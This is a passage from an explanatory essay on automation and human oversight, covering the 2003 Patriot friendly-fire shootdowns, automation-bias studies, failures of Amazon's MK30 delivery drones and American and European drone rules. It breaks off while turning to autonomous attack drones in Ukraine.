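Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works lower, among friendly jets and airliners. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to approve each step. The Army was pleased with the results and, in Hawley's view, became much too trusting.

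### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both men on the Tornado.

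The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

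The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the crew got no cockpit warning. Ground staff had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that the device answered any signal during the flight. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure could have disabled both modes.

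The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The exercises covered generic threats but not how to spot a false alarm. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation concluded the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, which would mean that the rules were partly at fault.

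The published accounts do not make clear which mode the battery was using. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The mode may have made little difference, because a crew trained to trust the classification, with a minute to act and no other information, would probably have approved the shot.

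### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They kept batteries in automatic mode but ordered launchers put on standby, so a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, White had listed avoiding American Patriots among his top concerns. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command centre also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front reported a missile heading for its own position. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each report made the operators more confident in the others.

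The extra report did little to justify that confidence, because the two batteries' mistakes could have the same cause. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles that did not exist. Interference of this kind can mislead two batteries at once.

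The Post, citing Central Command's summary, says the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the tactical director, who was in charge, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The accounts may be compatible, since an investigator could fairly describe an order that had this effect as an order to launch. The missile was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker as it nears its target. There was no ballistic missile for it to find, and it hit White's aircraft instead.

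The new safeguard failed because returning a launcher to ready both prepared it and gave it permission to fire. With a separate control for permission, the director could have prepared the launchers and still had the second look that commanders wanted.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

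| Kind of fault | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and software | Broad criteria matched a descending jet | Interference created a false missile track |
| Identification | The aircraft's IFF failed without warning | IFF could not correct a track of a missile that did not exist |
| Training | Crews learned to trust the system and fire early | Same training |
| Procedure | Self-defence rules did not guard against misclassification, and the return route ignored Patriot positions | "Ready" both prepared a launcher and released it to fire |
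| Communication | No direct link to headquarters | The director's order did not match the batteries' mode |

### Rare targets and frequent friends

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 30-day campaign. It judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

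The Patriot system and its crews wrongly destroyed two aircraft in 41,000 flights, a fatal error in one of every 20,500. But they engaged only eleven targets, the nine missiles and these two aircraft, so 18% of their targets were friendly. A crew that had watched thousands of aircraft pass safely had good reason to think the system reliable, but should still have doubted it when it identified a target as a missile.

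An operator's veto is useful only if the operator has information that the software lacks, such as a call from headquarters that a Tornado is on its way home. An operator who doubted the system without such information and vetoed half of the eleven engagements at random would have spared one aircraft on average and let four or five missiles through.

The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many training exercises. The faults also caused distrust. On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

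### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias includes missing a problem because the machine did not report it, as well as following the machine's bad advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors in an experiment with students on a simulated flight task (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999). Students without a computer aid caught 97% of the events they had to report, while students with an aid caught only 59% of the events that it missed. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the other gauges were correct and the students had learned to rely on them.

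In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to a Patriot crew's. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft with help from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Respondents also gave more weight to a human or AI adviser described as highly competent. These results fit the Army's experience after 1991, when Patriot was highly praised and crews had little training in its weaknesses. But the respondents were members of the public who were not under attack, so the experiment cannot show how large the bias is in a trained crew.

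Training in AI doesn't always keep people from following its bad advice. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the others, even though they were free to ignore the advice. Citigroup's trader, who clicked through 711 warnings, made the opposite mistake of ignoring a machine that was right.

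Hawley also warns that air defence operators who distrust the automation may try to handle too much themselves during a large missile attack and fall behind. In 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, after a software timing error kept a Patriot battery from intercepting it. A crew that rejected a correct warning would also let the missile through.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Teams tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Few of the experiments resembled combat, but the result undermines the common assumption that adding a human supervisor always makes a machine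 safer.

### Long watches and many machines

In 2004 the Army general responsible for air-defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The British psychologist Norman Mackworth had found part of the answer in the 1940s. In a test that imitated radar operators' work, he had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its hand. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

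People tend to monitor a reliable machine less closely, because they have less to do and less reason to check. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with people who monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, and about 80% when its reliability alternated between high and low. Armies can keep crews alert without making the weapon less reliable by inserting simulated false tracks during quiet periods, but in a war a crew may then mistake a real missile for an exercise.

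Iraq fired so few missiles that many of the roughly 60 Patriot units probably spent the month without a real target. People who supervise a machine for weeks without intervening get out of practice. When something odd happens, they must work out what the system is doing and why before they can decide what to do, and a Patriot crew has about a minute to do both.

A person supervising several machines can help only one at a time, so others may have to wait. Suppose that each machine needs a minute of attention every 20 minutes, at random times. With two machines, at any given moment while the supervisor is helping one, there is a 5% chance that the other also needs help. The chance that at least one other machine needs help rises to 37% with ten machines and 62% with twenty. In an attack, machines need help at the same time, so the real chances would be higher. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain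 found a similar limit in a 2007 simulation in which naval personnel redirected cruise missiles in flight. Operators coped with 8 or 12 missiles, but their performance fell with 16.

The tactical director in the F/A-18 case had a version of this problem. The director commanded several batteries, and the meaning of one short order depended on which mode the batteries were in.

### The USS Vincennes and human error

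People also misidentify aircraft, so an automated weapon that sometimes does the same could still be an improvement. Supporters of automation can cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship and took it for an F-14 fighter. They had about four minutes between its appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The official investigation blamed stress and human error.

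Ding puts more of the blame on the design. The display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times during the fight. An engineer at the contractor, RCA, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that showed the change, but was overruled. There is also evidence that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have heard, correctly, that the Navy aircraft was descending.

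On this account, Vincennes is a poor example of people acting alone. In a better example, American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, later reviewed the shootdown (GAO 1997).

People also misidentify aircraft, so removing automation would not end these accidents. But nobody has comparable error rates for people and machines, because calculating them would require knowing how many aircraft each had the chance to misidentify. A pilot's mistake also usually affects only one encounter, whereas a bad rule in Patriot's software was present in every battery that used that software.

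### Shootdowns since 2003

Missile crews have continued to shoot down friendly and civilian aircraft. In February 2019 an Indian battery destroyed an Indian Air Force helicopter, killing six airmen and a civilian on the ground. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iranian investigators reported that the crew had not realigned its radar after moving, so the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction, and that the operator fired after failing to reach headquarters. After an F-16 crashed in August 2024, Ukrainian officials considered friendly fire one possible cause, and a member of parliament blamed a Patriot.

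The case most similar to those of 2003 occurred on 22 December 2024, when the Aegis-equipped cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the downed jet survived. The ships had been under attack from Houthi missiles and drones. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that the Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group of ships and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that colleagues speak up when they see a mistake. The summary does not list automatic firing as a cause.

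Crewed fighters seem to have caused the losses of 2026. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March, and all six crew survived. Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) cites people familiar with the matter who suspect at least one Kuwaiti fighter. *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) reports that an American fighter shot down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December while both were defending ships against Iranian missiles and drones. The pilot survived, and the finding is preliminary. In both cases, crews had to identify friendly aircraft in crowded airspace under attack, and having a person in the cockpit did not prevent the error.

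### What the Army changed and what remains disputed

After White's death, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in that campaign. By luck, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, which may arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission to fire. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

The Army added oversight to the chain of command and incidents like those of 2003 to its training, which now teaches crews to question a track's classification. But it did not lengthen the training much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley reports that similar errors kept occurring in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

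The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley agrees about training but doubts it can be enough, because people are poor at watching a machine for long periods and then stepping in. American weapons like Patriot already had to operate under "positive human control". Nobody had clearly defined that phrase, and in practice a person sitting at the console could satisfy it. Governments are still arguing over how to word such requirements.

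Ding argues that armies should change how they buy software. Contractors settled the designs of both Aegis and Patriot early and heard from operators only near the end, when changes were expensive. The Tornado shootdown supports this argument well, because tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. The evidence from the F/A-18 shootdown is weaker, because ghost tracks from overlapping radars were harder to foresee.

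*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that commanders stop trying to control each of a machine's actions. They would instead set its purpose and limits in advance, as they do for subordinates who must act on their own. This is more realistic given how fast such weapons act, but it relies heavily on decisions made before the fighting starts. The Tornado's crew died partly because of one such decision, which was to use criteria meant to cover missiles worldwide in a war against one country.

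Limits on when a weapon may fire automatically look better supported than reliance on the crew's vigilance. Hawley accepts automatic fire against a mass of incoming ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm human operators. But a rule that allowed it against any ballistic missile would not have saved White, because the software had reported one. The rule would also have to depend on how many missiles are arriving and whether friendly aircraft are nearby. For a single track in busy airspace, the default should be to hold fire until a person with outside information approves the shot. Some real missiles would get through while the crew waited, and commanders would have to decide in advance how much of that risk to accept.

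## Delivery drones: engineered safeguards in civil airspace

A drone in flight has no default as simple as holding fire, which a Patriot battery can do in uncertain cases. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has crashed in tests and on customer flights, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, has published records of several of the crashes.

The MK30 has six propellers, weighs about 38 kilograms and cruises at about 30 metres a second. It takes off vertically, flies like an aeroplane to an address up to 12 kilometres away, drops a small package from about four metres and flies back, all without a pilot steering it.

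### Two crashes in the rain

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was flying MK30 delivery drones in light rain at its test range in Pendleton, Oregon. One had dropped its package and was coming in to land when it cut power to all six propellers, 66 metres above the ground. Four minutes later, another did the same at 56 metres. A fall from these heights takes about four seconds, which is too short for a supervisor to prevent the crash.

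Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation, uses NTSB documents to explain the cause of the crashes. The MK30 measured its height with *lidar*, a sensor that times the reflections of laser pulses. A software update had made the lidar more vulnerable to rain. The lidar falsely indicated that the drone had landed, so the software shut down the motors, as it should after a real landing. In a finding that appears in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the NTSB attributed one of the crashes to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

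The motor cut-off is a safeguard, because propellers that keep turning on the ground can injure someone. But the MK30 had no independent way to confirm that it had landed. Its predecessor, the MK27, had two additional sensors, metal prongs called squat switches that the ground pushed in at touchdown. According to a person familiar with the design, the MK27's software registered a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, possibly to save weight and cost, or because the new drone no longer needed to land in customers' yards.

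Suppose that each sensor falsely signals a landing once in 1,000 flights. A drone with one sensor would then stop its motors in mid-air once in 1,000 flights. If two of three sensors must agree and they fail independently, the motors stop in mid-air about three times in a million flights. Three lidars would not achieve this rate, because the same rain could cause false readings in all of them, much as the same interference could affect two Patriot batteries. A squat switch fails for different reasons, such as mud or a bent prong.

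Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that another system would have prevented the crashes. The company said it had found ways to replicate the switches and that the MK30 was safer than the MK27. The account of the switches rests on unnamed sources. Still, Amazon's fix followed the same principle. The software now uses several sensor inputs, so a bad lidar reading alone should not cause an accident.

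Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025 while it worked on the software. It said that the crashes were not the main reason and that dust could also disturb the altitude sensor (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, approved the changes on 12 March. As at Knight Capital, a software change had introduced a dangerous fault. But Amazon was still testing this upgrade, according to FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, so the drones fell on a test range.

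### Choosing a safe state

Even a small falling drone can hurt people. Five days after the Pendleton crashes, several drones in a light show over Orlando, Florida, lost control, and one hit a child in the face and chest, seriously injuring the child, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. Each common response to a fault has its own dangers.

| Fault or danger | Common response | When the response can be dangerous |
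|---|---|---|
| The radio link fails | Continue the planned route, or fly home | A rescue helicopter has entered the route |
| The satellite position fails | Navigate by camera, or land | The drone is over water or a road |
| The battery runs low | Land at the nearest prepared site | No site is within reach |
| One motor fails | Rebalance on the others and land | People are standing below |
| Control fails completely | Stop the motors and open a parachute | The drone is too low for the parachute to open |
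| Another aircraft comes close | Turn away or descend | There are cables or buildings below |

Losing the radio link is the easiest of these for a drone like the MK30 to handle, because its own computer does the flying. But the supervisor can no longer intervene, so the drone must act in a way other people can predict. Flying home may suit one drone but not a fleet. If a transmitter fails and forty drones return at once, they all arrive at the same few landing pads, possibly with little battery left.

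A parachute reduces the harm from a crash but does not remove it. Without air resistance, an MK30 that fell 66 metres would hit the ground with about 24,000 joules of energy. Under a parachute that slowed it to five metres a second, it would hit with about 470 joules. That is still about 14 times the highest limit, 34 joules, in the FAA's separate rule for small drones over people. The descent would take about 13 seconds, and a wind of five metres a second would carry the drone 66 metres sideways, perhaps into traffic.

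A drone's safe response to one hazard can also conflict with its response to another. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes Amazon's February 2025 test of a function called Safe Contingent Land at Pendleton. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone over a hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the drone above and descended away from it, but struck the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. In December, by contrast, drones had shut down their motors in the air. The NTSB attributed the February accident to the drone's failure to keep clear of the cart.

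### A crane, two cables and an apartment building

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones on commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the board's records, gives the sequence of events for the first drone and covers the second in a separate record.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a work site 2 kilometres from Amazon's depot |
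| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstructions |
| 7:30–8:00 | The crane's crew raises the boom |
| 9:47 | The first drone leaves the depot |
| 9:49 | It hits the boom, and its battery catches fire |
| 9:56 | The second drone leaves and heads the same way |
| 9:58 | It hits the boom |
| About midday | The ground crew's next scan is due |

Two scans a day cannot reliably detect a crane that goes up in half an hour. The reported heights also conflict. The route was about 61 metres above the ground, but the crane operator estimated that the drones hit the boom at 46 to 50 metres and that the boom reached 60. At least one of these figures must be off by more than ten metres, so a planned clearance smaller than that cannot be relied on to prevent a collision.

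The second crash was easier to prevent than the first, because more than seven minutes passed between the first collision and the second take-off. If Amazon had had a rule that closed a route whenever a drone on it stopped transmitting, the second drone would have stayed on the ground, even though nobody at the depot yet knew about the crane. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, told the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes seemed to show "a systemic problem".

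Amazon suspended its Arizona deliveries the next day and planned to resume them the day after (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The company said it had found no fault in the drones and had added inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. More inspections shorten the time a crane can stand on a route undetected, but the drone still depends on someone else to notice it.

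In November 2025 an Amazon MK30 drone struck an internet cable in Waco, Texas. Amazon said the drone then made a safe contingent landing, the function the company had tested at Pendleton. In February 2026 another MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. A witness filmed it moving slowly towards the wall, according to AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026).

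On 20 November 2026 an Amazon drone delivered shampoo to Jim Brennan's home in Huntington Woods, Michigan. As it climbed out of the yard it struck a fibre-optic cable, which Brennan said knocked off a propeller. The drone then hit a neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines. Nobody was hurt. The FAA is investigating (Gil, 2026, *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*).

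Cameras and lidar have trouble detecting thin cables, and a drone that delivers to back yards has to descend and climb among them. Amazon could check the space above each drop point before the first delivery and refuse addresses where a cable crosses that space, though it would lose some customers.

### Geofences and other aircraft

A *geofence* is a boundary on a digital map that a drone is programmed not to cross. It can keep the drone inside an approved area or outside a forbidden one, such as the approach to a runway. Governments are discussing similar limits on where and when autonomous weapons can operate.

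In January 2025 DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, replaced its geofences around American airports and other sensitive places with warnings that pilots can dismiss. DJI argued that responsibility belongs to the operator. The change turned a hard limit into a soft one, and people can easily click through warnings, as Citigroup's trader did.

A map cannot show other aircraft, so drones also need a way to *detect and avoid* them. The simplest way is to receive ADS-B signals, in which an aircraft broadcasts its position from satellite navigation by radio. A drone can pick up these signals long before a camera could detect the aircraft. In the United States, many small aircraft that stay away from busy airports do not have to carry ADS-B, so a drone has to use cameras, microphones or radar to detect them.

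An MK30 flying at 30 metres a second and a light aircraft flying head-on towards it at 60 approach each other at 90 metres a second. If the drone's cameras detect the aircraft one kilometre away, the drone has about 11 seconds to get out of the way. Amazon says that it demonstrated its system to the FAA at its test site, where the drone steered away from real aircraft, and that the FAA then approved flights beyond the operator's sight. A demonstration can show that the system can work, but Amazon would need a great many encounters, including some in bad light and against cluttered ground, to measure how often it fails.

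### A monitor that takes over in time

A drone's main software may be too complicated to test in every situation, especially if it includes machine learning. A run-time monitor avoids this problem because it has far less to check.

Take a drone approaching a geofence, with a backup program that only brakes and hovers. The monitor must act while there is still room to stop. If the drone's speed over the ground is *v*, the delay before braking begins is *t*, the braking rate is *a* and the allowance for position errors is *m*, the monitor must take over at a distance of

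*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*

With a delay of half a second, braking at 3 metres per second squared and a 10-metre allowance, the distances are as follows.

| Speed over the ground | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Takeover distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 17 m | 32 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 67 m | 87 m |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 150 m | 175 m |
| 40 m/s (30 m/s plus a tailwind of 10 m/s) | 20 m | 267 m | 297 m |

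Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, so a monitor with one fixed takeover distance would take over too early for a slow drone or too late for a fast one. The tailwind also lengthens the braking distance by raising ground speed, and an engineer who used airspeed instead would set the takeover distance more than 120 metres too short.

With a drone flying at 30 metres a second, an attentive person who took a second and a half to react would need only 30 metres more distance than the monitor. The monitor's main advantage is that it checks every drone many times a second, however long it runs, whereas the Patriot crews got bored on their long watches.

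If a monitor reads the same lidar as the main software, one bad reading can cause errors in both. A monitor that kept the first drone in Tolleson on its approved route would not have prevented it from hitting the crane, because the crane was on that route. Designers also have to choose how cautious to make the monitor. A larger safety margin prevents more breaches but causes more needless stops, which can create new risks, such as when a drone stops over a road.

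### The American rules

Since 2016, a rule called Part 107 has required most commercial drones to stay within sight of their pilot or of observers unless the FAA grants a waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. Amazon flies its delivery drones under an air carrier's certificate and an exemption. On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace case-by-case permission with standard rules for flights beyond the operator's sight.

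The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule (DroneXL, 2026). Congress set a separate deadline of 7 December. On 3 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The details below therefore come from the proposal and may change.

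The proposal sets limits mainly by the population density of the area below, which it divides into five categories, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An operator with a *permit*, the simpler approval, could fly only over the three least dense. Flying over the other two would require an *operating certificate*, which involves more FAA oversight. Nobody could fly over large open-air gatherings such as concerts. A permit for package delivery would also cap the fleet at 100 active drones of up to 25 kilograms each, so Amazon would need a certificate for the MK30 wherever it flew.

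Manufacturers would test their drones against standards agreed by the industry, and the FAA would accept the results instead of certifying each design as it usually does. The FAA says this would cut costs and speed up progress. The approach would also rely on manufacturers to find their own mistakes, so the standards would need to require tests in rain and dust after each software change to catch failures like the one at Pendleton.

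Individual staff would not need a pilot's certificate. The company would be responsible for training its *flight coordinators*, who supervise the drones and give them high-level commands. The FAA would decide case by case how many drones a coordinator could handle, according to FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

This is better than a single number, because the right figure depends on how often the drones need help. If each of twenty drones needs a minute of attention every 20 minutes, there is a 62% chance that another is waiting while the supervisor helps one. That chance falls to about 3% if each drone needs a minute of attention only every ten hours. But a thunderstorm or a satellite navigation failure affects the whole fleet at once, so the FAA should ask operators how their coordinators would cope with that as well as with an average day.

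Drones would have to broadcast *remote identification*, a radio signal that gives their identity and position. The police can use this signal to trace a drone that flies somewhere it shouldn't, but not to stop it.

Operators would also have to report every loss of control, any damage above $500, security breaches and failures of automated services, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Reporting harmless losses of control may be the most useful requirement, since these incidents can reveal the same faults that could make a drone fall on a house.

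### Europe's risk assessment

The European Union divides drone flights into three categories. Low-risk flights within the pilot's sight need no permission, and the riskiest, such as those carrying passengers, need certification like that of an airliner. For flights in between, which include most deliveries, operators generally use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities.

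The operator first scores the risk to people on the ground. In version 2.5 of the method, a drone up to three metres across with a top speed of up to 35 metres a second scores 3 over land with fewer than five people per square kilometre. Each tenfold rise in the density limit adds one point, so the same drone scores 6 over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre. A parachute or similar device can lower the score by up to two points if it meets the strictest tests.

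The operator then rates the chance of meeting another aircraft. Together, the two ratings determine which of six reliability levels the operation must meet. Each level corresponds to a maximum rate at which the operator may lose control.

| Flight over the suburb | Low chance of meeting aircraft | Medium chance of meeting aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| No parachute (score 6) | Once in 100,000 hours | Once in 100,000 hours |
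| Best parachute (score 4) | Once in 1,000 hours | Once in 10,000 hours |

A simple calculation explains the strictest figure in the table. The method aims for no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. If a crash kills everyone within an area of 65 square metres, and everyone in that suburb is outdoors, each crash would kill 0.13 people on average. The operator could therefore lose control no more than once in 130,000 flight hours.

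The European method gives an operator a clear reason to fit a parachute, because a better one reduces the evidence required on everything else. Its weakness is that few operators have flown enough hours to prove a rate of one in 100,000, so they have to rely on engineering arguments and test results. The Pendleton crashes, however, came from a fault that the design was supposed to exclude. The American categories and the European scores both limit how many people a crash could hurt, but neither would have revealed the crane standing on the route, because the operator is responsible for keeping the map up to date.

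### How often the drones crash

Nobody publishes an accident rate for delivery drones, but the available figures allow a rough estimate. Amazon told Gil that its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day and have delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026. Gil lists two crashes this year. If "hundreds of thousands" means between 200,000 and 900,000 flights, Amazon has had one crash per 100,000 to 450,000 flights. At 6,000 flights a day, that rate would mean a crash every 17 to 75 days.

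If an average flight lasts ten minutes, the drones crash between one and six times per 100,000 flight hours. Private and other small aircraft in the United States have roughly five accidents per 100,000 hours, many of which hurt the people on board. The drones look reasonably safe by that comparison, although without a parachute they would miss the European method's target for a suburb. Their true crash rate could be higher, because Gil's list includes only crashes that attracted attention. The FAA could settle the question by publishing the reports required under Part 108 alongside the number of hours flown.

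### Pilots, operators and residents

The fiercest dispute over Part 108 is about right of way. Drones must currently yield to all crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones in many places, but not near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace, or over the most densely populated areas.

AOPA and the Air Line Pilots Association fear that the proposal would make flying more dangerous for crewed aircraft, Daleo reports in FLYING magazine. Agricultural pilots are especially at risk because they spray crops at very low heights. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) warns that many of the proposal's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft".

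The pilots have the better argument on this point, because a duty to yield to a drone does little good if the pilot cannot see it. FAA guidance estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to spot another aircraft, recognise the danger and change course. At a closing speed of 90 metres a second, the pilot would have to see the drone from more than 1,100 metres away, and a drone two or three metres across is very hard to see at that distance.

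The drone operator DroneUp also opposes giving drones priority over these aircraft. It would rather require every crewed aircraft to broadcast its position. That would help drones avoid them all, but pilots would bear the cost, and some fly old aircraft with no electrical system and would need portable transmitters. The FAA reopened public comments on the issue in January 2026. A month later, GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) called on the agency to plan better for how drones will communicate with and avoid other aircraft.

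Industry groups told the FAA that its emphasis on simple, automated controls would in effect prevent a human pilot from taking over, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). DroneUp wants to keep the remote pilot role and its training. A pilot could not have helped in the four seconds at Pendleton, but might help a drone that is hovering beside a building because its camera system is misreading the surroundings. The FAA could allow manual control for slower problems like this without making safety depend on it.

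Residents' main objection is often noise. Neighbours complained again after the Michigan crash, and IBTimes UK took its headline, *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'* (2026), from one of those complaints. The FAA considers noise before it lets Amazon expand, as in its *Environmental Assessment for Drone Package Delivery in Texas* (2026). But its standard measure averages sound over a whole day and night, which makes dozens of short, loud flights look milder than they may seem to someone in the garden. Brennan's home is now on a no-drone list, which should end deliveries there but probably won't stop drones from flying over on their way to the neighbours.

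## Attack drones in Ukraine that work without a radio link

An attack drone steered by a pilot is normally lost if its radio link is cut, whereas a delivery drone can usually finish its route or fly home. In Ukraine, both armies deliberately cut each other's links, so both have fitted drones with software that can finish an attack without a pilot. Most of this software steers the drone towards a target that a person has already chosen. Some Russian drones appear to choose the target themselves, and Ukrainian investigators believe that one of these killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

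### How jamming defeats a pilot

The typical attack drone at the front is a *first-person-view* (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. Its pilot watches the camera picture through goggles and steers by radio until the drone hits something. A jammer floods the same frequencies with noise. Radio signals weaken with distance, so a jammer beside the target can drown out the signal from a pilot several kilometres away. The link therefore tends to fail in the last seconds of the attack.

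In May 2023 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to jamming. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, joined a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024 and left six months later "a bit disillusioned", largely because the drones were easy to jam.

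One way to prevent jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unreels behind it, but the cable adds weight and shortens the drone's range. Software that takes over from the pilot avoids both drawbacks.

Designers could instead make a drone abort its mission when it loses its radio link, for example by crashing in an empty field. That would be a sensible safe state in peacetime, but in a war the enemy could trigger it by jamming the link, so neither army has much reason to adopt it.

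### Where the human decision falls

| Kind of drone | What a person decides | What the software decides | Age of the last human decision at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
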